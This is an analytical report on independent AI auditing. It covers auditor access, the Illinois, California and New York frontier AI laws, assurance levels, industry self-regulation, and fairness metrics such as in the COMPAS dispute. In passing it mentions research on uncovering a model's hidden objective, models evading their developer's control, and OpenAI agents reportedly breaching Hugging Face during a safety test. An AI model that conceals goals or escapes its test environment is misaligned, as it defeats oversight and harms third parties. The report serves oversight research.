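The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors against minimum standards and match them to audits. AI companies that opted in would finance the system through pooled fees. The memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies, so Congress should give agencies a role in overseeing private auditors instead of relying on agencies to do all the testing.

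The plan directly addresses the vendor's ability to choose a lenient auditor, but participation is optional, so it depends on customers, insurers or regulators penalising companies that stay out. If partisan pressure threatens federal agencies, as the plan argues, it could also threaten a clearinghouse under direct government oversight. Spreading audits among private firms may reduce that risk, but the clearinghouse would still decide which firms qualified.

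The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published the same month, focuses more on what auditors examine. It warns that a badly designed auditing system could overlook the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's law on auditing hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

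These warnings reveal a gap in the clearinghouse plan. Even a fully independent auditor assigned to the hiring tool could miss a severe disadvantage for older applicants if the accepted procedure covers only race and sex, and the vendor could then advertise that the tool had passed. Assignment also helps less if the available auditors think alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite the Center's researchers on the "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and AI companies' staff, which risks creating a "monoculture". Random assignment would remove favouritism, but auditors from such a group would still miss the same problems. A clearinghouse would need to recruit auditors with varied backgrounds and set broad enough criteria before its method of assignment mattered much.

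### What each kind of access can reveal

Auditors find different faults depending on whether they send test applications to the hiring tool, examine its scores and past decisions, inspect the model and its training data, or talk to the people who build and use it.

| Access | A fault it can find | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the system | The tool gives a lower score when the auditor adds a career gap to an otherwise identical application | The vendor has answered the auditor's queries with a different, fairer model |
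| Scores and logs | Many older applicants pass by a tiny margin, so a slightly higher cut-off would exclude them | The tool rejects people who would have done the job well, since nobody observed them at work |
| Weights (the model's learned numerical settings) and training data | The vendor measured accuracy on applications it had also used for training, which inflated the result | Recruiters ignore the tool's recommendations for one group |
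| Interviews and documents | Managers knew of complaints about the tool and released it anyway | A fault that nobody at the company has noticed |

The auditor needs cooperation from both the vendor and the employer because each holds part of the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe, for example, how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system and failed to give the state auditor credible, complete and timely records. An employer should therefore use the purchase contract to require the vendor to cooperate with audits.

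Auditors can use their access to run their own tests or to check tests the company has already run. Lam and colleagues note that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping, but they build their framework around checking the company's evidence. They do so partly because it is efficient and partly because auditors may struggle to be impartial about tests they designed themselves. When a vendor has an incentive to choose flattering tests, a sensible compromise is for the auditor to check the vendor's evidence and independently repeat a sample of the tests.

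### Whether querying the system is enough

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites research concluding that query-only (black-box) access is insufficient for many rigorous audits. An auditor who sees only a system's answers may not discover why it gave them or what it would do in untested situations. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which researchers tried to uncover a model's hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team limited to queries did not.

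Cen and Alur agree that queries have blind spots but argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Evidence from queries comes directly from the system's behaviour, and the auditor can reuse the same test after the vendor changes the underlying technology. Cen and Alur think auditors often do not need access to the whole development process.

Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on what it is checking. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied how much of a target model each could see, how many queries it could send and how large it was, using size as a proxy for computing power. More queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring the gap between two groups' average predictions. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive for detecting a developer that had swapped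 in the answer to a different input. In lie-detection tests on four large language models, access to the first internal layer was crucial, but deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

The fairness and manipulation experiments used small, purpose-built classifiers, so they cannot establish how many queries an audit of a commercial hiring tool needs. Their results do fit the basic statistical point that larger samples give more precise estimates. If an auditor tests 200 men and 200 women and finds selection rates of 30% and 22.5%, the gap is 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 16. With 800 people in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to about 3 to 12, and inspecting the model's weights would be a poor substitute for that larger sample.

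Cen and Alur's comparison of audits with hypothesis tests shows why the burden of proof matters here. The smaller test cannot justify failing the tool if the auditor presumes that it treats men and women equally until the evidence shows otherwise, but it also cannot justify passing the tool if the vendor must show that the gap is below 5 points. The audit criteria should specify who bears the burden of proof before anyone sees the results.

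### Trade secrets and security

Companies rightly reply that deeper access could expose trade secrets, personal information and security weaknesses. Goyal and colleagues note that even querying a model can help someone reconstruct some of its features, extract some of its training data or learn how to bypass its safeguards. A hiring vendor's training data may also include the career histories of thousands of people who never agreed to share them with an auditor.

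Such risks are a better reason to control access than to refuse it. Kalkar and colleagues propose security checks on auditors, enforceable confidentiality agreements and secure environments that restrict copying. The auditor would explain in advance which evidence it needed and why. If the company objected, it would have to suggest an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would decide. Kalkar and colleagues borrow from the Digital Services Act, which requires researchers to show that their requests for platform data are necessary and proportionate, and allows platforms to offer other data instead.

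These arrangements cost money, and a small vendor may find a secure review environment excessive for a simple scoring tool. It could first let the auditor query the tool and read its logs, then allow a supervised inspection if that left questions unresolved. Kalkar and colleagues would also let auditors report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The employer's contract could treat that result as not passing, so the vendor would gain nothing by withholding evidence.

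## Auditing the developers of the most capable models

Auditors and vendors can at least agree on what to measure in a hiring tool, because it does one job. A general-purpose model is harder to audit because it can write software, answer medical questions and help plan a cyberattack, and its developer may use it internally long before customers can. Illinois is the first US state to require the largest developers of such models to hire an independent auditor every year. Its law specifies who needs an audit and what they must publish, but is much vaguer about the standards the auditor should apply.

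### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The audit duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Companies with less revenue are exempt from the audit even if their models are equally powerful.

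The Act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a chatbot that encourages one person to self-harm and a model that discriminates against job applicants.

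The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. From 1 January 2028 they must also hire an auditor each year, and publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

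Under the Illinois Act, the auditor checks compliance only with Section 10, which covers the framework, the reports that developers publish with each new model, summaries of risks from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers fall outside Section 10, so a developer could breach either and still receive a clean audit report. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations in general.

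Under the Act's independence rules, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Unlike the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, the Act does not expressly bar a firm from auditing controls it helped to design. It also does not limit how many years a firm may serve the same client or how much of its income may come from that client.

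The Act's rules on access are more generous. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require confidentiality, make the auditor read documents on its premises, and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are understandable, but an auditor who cannot keep notes will find it hard to show a second auditor how it reached its conclusion.

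The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also explain the audit's methods, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest among the staff involved. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, with redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but even then the developer may redact it. (Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently expected some to reach them.)

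A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. For any company above the revenue threshold, the first penalty would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A developer also faces a penalty if it fails to follow its own framework. An unfavourable report doesn't trigger a penalty by itself, but it could give the attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act, much of the evidence of such a failure.

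### Which standards could the auditor use?

The Act requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it does not define the phrase or name anyone to define it. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements, and they do not cover whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The legislature may have meant the phrase more loosely, but AI auditors have not yet agreed on standards that it could refer to.

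Audit procedures are less of a problem than audit criteria. ISO's guidelines for auditing management systems already cover planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting. Accountants also have attestation standards for subjects other than financial statements, and use them for SOC 2 reports on a company's security controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes a new product that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests of AI agents and quarterly retesting. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, and the product concerns agents, not a developer's whole approach to catastrophic risk. Still, it shows that established audit procedures can accommodate tests of AI.

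Audit criteria are harder to find. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) calls NIST's framework the only generally recognised one for managing AI risk. That framework sets no pass marks, so an auditor in Illinois will rely mainly on the document the developer wrote.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to delay any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and uses a 20-question quiz to measure whether the help is substantial. The auditor can confirm that the company followed its framework by checking that staff ran the quiz, that the model scored below the cut-off and that a senior manager approved the release. But the Act gives the auditor little basis for judging whether the quiz can detect a dangerous model, because it only requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches"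 setting and assessing its thresholds. The same weakness let the hiring vendor keep its certificate while selling a poor tool.

There is a reasonable case for letting developers write their own criteria, because legislators would struggle to set technical thresholds that stayed sensible for even a year, and publishing a framework at least exposes its weaknesses to criticism. But penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks encourages them to write vague ones. A developer that promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" has much less to fear from an audit than one that commits to a specific score on a specific test.

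California and Virginia may eventually supply some of the missing detail. Besides creating the designation scheme described in the previous section, California's SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verifiers, according to the Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on these measures. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, and its legislators could consider a bill in early 2027. An Illinois auditor could cite either state's standards as best practice if they are ready in time.

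### Neither California nor New York requires an audit

Illinois's law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws use the same thresholds for computing operations and revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
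|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Published framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not require an audit, although reports have disagreed about whether New York requires one. Large developers must describe in their framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and must disclose with each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could truthfully report that none were. The office that will administer the law can add reporting and publication requirements, but that power does not obviously extend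 to ordering audits.

The law's history probably explains some of the confusion. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment replaced the entire original article, so descriptions based on the older text are unreliable. Levi and colleagues, for example, give New York a threshold of 100 casualties and a test of $100 million in computing costs. The current statute has neither and uses the same 50-person threshold as Illinois. Levi and colleagues are right about the audit, though, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also describes Illinois's duty as having "no analog" in the other two states.

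New York's law is slightly stricter than Illinois's in one respect, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject in the framework, whereas Illinois requires them to describe how they "approach" it. New York's wording would be more useful to an auditor, but the state has no auditor. California's law is the oldest of the three, and its effect is still uncertain. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California implements the law will have consequences well beyond the state.

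### Four levels of assurance

Under the Illinois law, one firm could audit a developer by reading its policies for a week and another by spending months with its staff and systems, and both would report on "substantial compliance". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart.

| Level | Evidence and scope | What the conclusion can support | Feasible now? |
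|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and looks mainly at a particular system | Limited confidence in that system's properties | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the organisation | More confidence, extending to risks across the company | A near-term goal |
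| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | High confidence about the company as a whole | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough access and verification to detect a company that is trying to deceive the auditor | The auditor can rule out deception on any matter of substance | No |

Auditors are meant to get deeper access at higher levels. This access can include a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company allocated computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. If some of this is too sensitive to share directly, an AI system could summarise it for the auditors.

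Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the general baseline for frontier AI because leading developers and evaluators have already shown it is feasible. Much of the industry would still have to improve to meet it, since most outside assessments use only public information and products.

For the companies closest to the state of the art, the recommended near-term goal is AAL-2, because some of their most serious risks lie largely outside the released product. One example is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Li (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes as having happened during a safety test. An auditor who examined only the released model would have had no reason to look at how OpenAI isolated its test environment. AAL-2 audits are meant to cover such questions, along with information security and how managers decide what is safe enough to release.

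The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, would be preferable if they were available, because an AAL-2 auditor still accepts some of the company's claims without verifying them, and a developer under pressure to release a model has a motive to withhold bad results. But Brundage and colleagues consider these levels not yet technically and organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilot audits to change that. Requiring them immediately would oblige developers to obtain audits that no auditor could carry out.

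The Illinois statute does not specify these or any other levels. The audit's scope resembles AAL-2 because it includes internal use of models and the company's controls, and the access clause would allow an audit of that depth. But a cautious AAL-1 review might also satisfy the statute. The required account of methods and evidence should let an informed reader tell which kind of audit took place, unless the developer redacts too much of it.

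The proposal also covers more kinds of risk than the Illinois law. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as users becoming addicted to AI or getting its help to harm themselves. They would let auditors define their own measures instead of only confirming that the company met the ones it chose. That would address the problem of companies setting their own tests, but it would also give auditors more discretion.

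### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk among the signatories. Their companies are to set up robust internal controls, work with an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and form a board committee to review the findings. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

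Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it can't be enforced in court. Its text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, gave a more critical summary of the terms: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Desai's main complaint is that the accord does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep their promise while commissioning audits of very different quality. The complaint is fair, although Desai's company would benefit from the accreditation and minimum qualifications Desai recommends. Even the short Illinois rules on fees and financial interests would be an improvement, and signatories could adopt them voluntarily now.

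*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force ("SI" apparently stands for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI) has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Developers that comply will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. They will also have signed contracts and settled what the auditors may look at before anyone has published standards for the work.

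### The planned standards authority

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may write those standards themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

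The authority would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Li, citing The Information, adds that the working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, which could duplicate the work of the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The group expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first evaluations. Some in the industry fear that the authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially those that release open models and have little say in writing the rules.

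The model for the plan is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the new body would have. That is a large omission, because much of FINRA's strength comes from public law. Brokerage firms that deal with the public must generally join FINRA, which can fine or expel them and is supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI developer could leave a purely voluntary authority if it disliked a decision.

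The companies originally wanted federal oversight. According to Stan, that version stalled when a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration, and Li reports that Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed it. In July, before the plan changed, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) had argued that the effectiveness of a FINRA-style regulator would depend on its design. Removing the government supervisor is one of the most consequential design changes possible.

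Supporters of self-regulation argue on practical grounds that the White House prefers it, Congress has moved slowly, and developers understand their own models better than any agency does. A White House official quoted in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) said the companies first had to agree among themselves on what they wanted. Private standards could also arrive years before public ones, and legislators could later make them compulsory.

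Critics doubt that companies will keep to standards when doing so becomes expensive. Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI and contributed to Brundage and colleagues' paper, told Curi that voluntary disclosure is welcome but rests only on companies' goodwill. The three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would go much further, but none is law. They would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

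The Illinois statute gives the dispute legal consequences. If the authority's rules become the industry's "best practices", Illinois auditors will have good reason to follow them, and the audited companies will have helped write the rules for the audits that state law requires them to undergo. Such rules might still be better than none, but they would be much easier to defend if auditors, the state and independent researchers had votes on them, and if the authority published its reasons for rejecting stricter ones.

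### Auditors with close ties to developers

Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of them have worked for the companies that build them. Curi describes criticism of METR, a research non-profit that tests advanced models and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just moved to METR. Some in government also object to evaluators' connections with effective altruism, a movement that has put much of its money and effort into reducing catastrophic risks from AI.

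METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that former employees are well suited to the work. Even if all of this is true, the concern remains. A ban on financial interests, like the one in Illinois, wouldn't necessarily cover a marriage, a friendship or the hope of a future job, although the Illinois report must disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone involved. The planned authority could add another tie. Li reports that the working group's candidates for scientific adviser included Christiano and METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, although the group had not approached everyone on its list.

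The charge about effective altruism is a weaker argument against auditors' independence. When the client pays, the usual worry is that the auditor will be too lenient. A belief that AI is dangerous might make an auditor too severe, but it gives them no reason to be lenient. It could still affect which risks they look for first.

Larger assurance firms and contractors such as Booz Allen have fewer of these ties but less experience with frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting, so that an accounting firm could, for instance, manage the audit and hire specialists to test the model. Illinois permits this, since it accepts auditors who have experience contracting with technical experts. The specialists would come from the same small community but would not have the final say on the audit's conclusion.

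### Models that change between audits

Annual audits work better for a company's accounts than for its AI models. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make parts of an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Suppose a developer in Illinois receives a clean report in March 2028 and releases a much more capable model in April. The developer must publish its own risk assessment of the new model by the release date, but no auditor has to check that assessment until the next annual audit. That could be nearly a year later, after the company has already replaced the model.

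An audit of the organisation goes out of date more slowly than a test of a single model. Who can veto a release, how the company protects its model weights and whether staff can report concerns change less often than the models. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing these matters periodically and after major releases or serious incidents, with automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, which would lapse when those assumptions no longer held.

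Illinois requires none of these additions, but a developer could agree to them in its contract with the auditor. The auditor could state in the March report that its findings on biological risk apply only to the models the company had at the time. The company could also commit to a short review before each release that exceeds a stated level of capability. Customers and insurers would then know in April that the March findings did not cover the new model.

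## Choosing a measure of fairness

Before an auditor can hold the hiring vendor to a limit on unequal treatment, someone must decide which inequality to measure. Earlier sections used the impact ratio, but there are many alternatives. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) discusses eleven measures that compare a tool's predictions with outcomes, and a tool can easily pass some while failing others.

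### One tool, four results

Groups A and B each send 1,000 applications. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified, meaning they would do the job well. These shares are the groups' *base rates*. The tool selects 500 people from A and 200 from B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected (true positives, TP) | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified but selected (false positives, FP) | 100 | 40 |
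| Qualified but rejected (false negatives, FN) | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 400 | 760 |

An auditor can calculate four measures from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 50% | 20% | Unequal; impact ratio 0.4 |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% | Equal |
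| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% | Unequal |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% | Equal |

The vendor can truthfully advertise that the tool finds 80% of the qualified people in each group and that 80% of the people it selects are qualified. A rejected applicant from group B can correctly object that the impact ratio is half the four-fifths rule's threshold.

Improving the tool's result on one measure worsens its results on others. If the tool keeps selecting 500 people from A, it has to select 400 from B to reach an impact ratio of 0.8. Only 200 people in B are qualified, so at least half of those selections would be mistakes. Cutting A's selections to 250 would also raise the ratio to 0.8, but the tool would then reject at least half of A's qualified applicants. The vendor could instead equalise the false positive rates by selecting 160 unqualified people from B,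 but precision in B would fall to 50% and the impact ratio would rise only to 0.64.

### The moral idea behind each measure

Equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity, mean that applicants from groups A and B are equally likely to be selected, or P(selected | A) = P(selected | B). The idea is that groups should share an opportunity in proportion to how many of their members apply. This is attractive when people distrust the record of who is qualified, for instance because past managers underrated group B. But as Hedden points out, even a perfectly accurate tool would fail the test when base rates differ. In the example, selecting exactly the 700 qualified applicants would still give an impact ratio of 0.4.

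The four-fifths rule tests selection rates, but a few people can decide the result. In the earlier example of 200 men and 200 women, recommending three more women would have raised the impact ratio from 0.75 to exactly 0.8. The result also depends on comparing selection rates rather than rejection rates. In the same data, the rejection rates are 77.5% for women and 70% for men, and dividing the lower by the higher gives about 0.9, well above the threshold. New York City's hiring law also relies on impact ratios, which mean little without the underlying counts, especially for small groups.

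Equal true positive rates require that qualified people have the same chance of being selected whatever their group: P(selected | qualified, A) = P(selected | qualified, B). *Equalised odds* also requires equal false positive rates, so unqualified people must have the same chance of being selected in both groups. False positives and false negatives rarely matter equally. A false positive in hiring gives an unqualified person an interview, but in a criminal court it can keep someone in jail.

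Equal precision, or *predictive parity*, means that selected people from groups A and B are equally likely to be qualified, or P(qualified | selected, A) = P(qualified | selected, B). The employer then has no reason to discount recommendations of people from one group.

Calibration applies the same idea to every score instead of a single cut-off: P(qualified | score = s, A) = P(qualified | score = s, B) = s. In each group, 70% of the people who score 0.7 should be qualified. Equal precision does not guarantee this. Among the people the example tool rejects, 20% of those from A are qualified but only 5% of those from B, so giving them all the same score would mislead the employer.

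Counterfactual fairness concerns individuals. It requires that an applicant face the same odds as they would have faced as a member of another group. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines it with the formula P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a), where Ŷ is the prediction, A is the protected trait and X is everything else on record about the person. A←a′ means changing the trait from a to a′ and carrying through every effect of the change.

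Swapping the name on an application is not enough to test whether a woman would have been treated the same if she had been a man, because as a man she might not have had a career gap. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. The insurer therefore overcharges them even though it doesn't record race, and adding race to the model can remove the overcharge.

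The weakness of this measure is that someone has to supply the causal model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that users must first choose which alternative worlds to consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a deeper objection. If society steers men towards mathematics, studying mathematics may be part of what being a man involves, in which case the model cannot change a person's sex and leave everything else the same. Two auditors who disagree about this could reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

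### Why the measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that a group's base rate determines how precision and the two error rates are related. For a group of N people, p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is precision, FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate, which is 1 minus the true positive rate.

1. The group has pN qualified people, and the tool selects pN × (1 − FNR) of them.
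2. For every correct selection, the tool makes (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. The number of false positives is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. Dividing by the number of unqualified people, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. If precision and the false negative rate are equal across groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates. The main exception is a precision of 100%, which makes both false positive rates zero. A tool that never selected an unqualified person could satisfy all three measures even if it missed a fifth of the qualified people in each group.

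*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of qualified people. The conditions are calibration, the same average score for qualified people in both groups (x), and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups (y). Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). If two groups share x and y but have different base rates, this equation holds for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

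Both results are arithmetic, so they apply to human recruiters as much as to software, and no better algorithm can avoid them. But they do not show that fairness is impossible, which measure to give up, or that a tool with unequal error rates has wronged anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend a measure, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

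A longer checklist doesn't solve the problem either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that whenever two groups' data differ at all, a tool can satisfy any finite list of criteria of the kind the paper studies and still violate another. The paper also sorts the best-known measures into three families (equal distributions of scores, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same in both groups) and shows that any two conflict when base rates differ, unless the score is useless or perfect. In the general theorem, the violated criterion could concern any statistical difference between the groups, including one that nobody has moral reason to care about. Still, the theorem counts against a certificate that calls a tool "fair" without listing the measures.

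### The COMPAS dispute

This mathematics became prominent because of COMPAS, a program US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its journalists matched scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrest records. They treated any score above 4 out of 10 as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Unlike in hiring, a positive prediction here is bad for the person being assessed.

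| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica complained that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk label. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the program's maker, Northpointe, rejected the charge of racial bias, pointing to predictive parity. Other researchers added that the scores were well calibrated. Some critics also thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova found that large differences in error rates remained at a cut-off of 7.

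Chouldechova's identity gives a rough idea of how much the difference in base rates contributed to the gap in false positive rates. Across all defendants in ProPublica's data, precision was 61% and the false negative rate was 37%. If COMPAS had matched those figures exactly for both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, so most of the gap would have remained.

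That calculation does not show that COMPAS is fair, because the base rates count arrests rather than crimes. Kusner and colleagues describe how heavier policing of a neighbourhood can produce more arrests even when its residents are no more likely to break the law. Equal error rates would not correct the resulting unfairness, because those errors are themselves measured against arrest records. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports a separate, important mistake in the datasets that ProPublica built to study two-year reoffending, which a growing number of fairness studies have reused. The identity holds for any data, but these problems make the size of the well-known gap in Broward County less certain.

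### How far approximate equality helps

Few employers need error rates to match exactly between groups. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) calculates which combinations of precision and error rates remain possible when each measure only has to match within a tolerance. With a tolerance of five percentage points, it finds many when the groups' base rates differ by less than 20 points.

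The base rates in the hiring example differ by 30 points, but a more accurate tool could still bring the two groups within five points of each other on all three measures. Suppose it selected 440 people from A, of whom 400 were qualified, and 186 from B, of whom 160 were qualified. Precision would be 91% for A and 86% for B, the true positive rate would be 80% for both, and the false positive rates would be 8% and 3%. This fits a second theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, under which approximate fairness on their three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Here the improvement comes from better prediction, with 66 mistaken selections instead of 140.

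However, a tolerance in percentage points can hide a large relative difference. An unqualified applicant from A would still be about two and a half times as likely to pass as one from B. The impact ratio would be 0.42, barely better than before, so approximate equality on the other measures does almost nothing to help a vendor meet the four-fifths rule.

Even if a suitable selection is arithmetically possible, that does not mean anyone can build a tool to make it. Bell and colleagues tested their claim on five real datasets by having an optimiser pick groups of people whose outcomes were already known. Success proves that a suitable selection exists, but not that a vendor could find it from application forms. The optimiser also failed in some cases where base rates were close. For one Ukrainian-language exam, with base rates of 4% for female students and 11% for male students, it found no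 suitable selection of any size. For a mathematics exam with a wider gap of 12 points between rural and urban students, it found suitable selections at sizes from 5% to 90% of the students.

### Matching the measure to the decision

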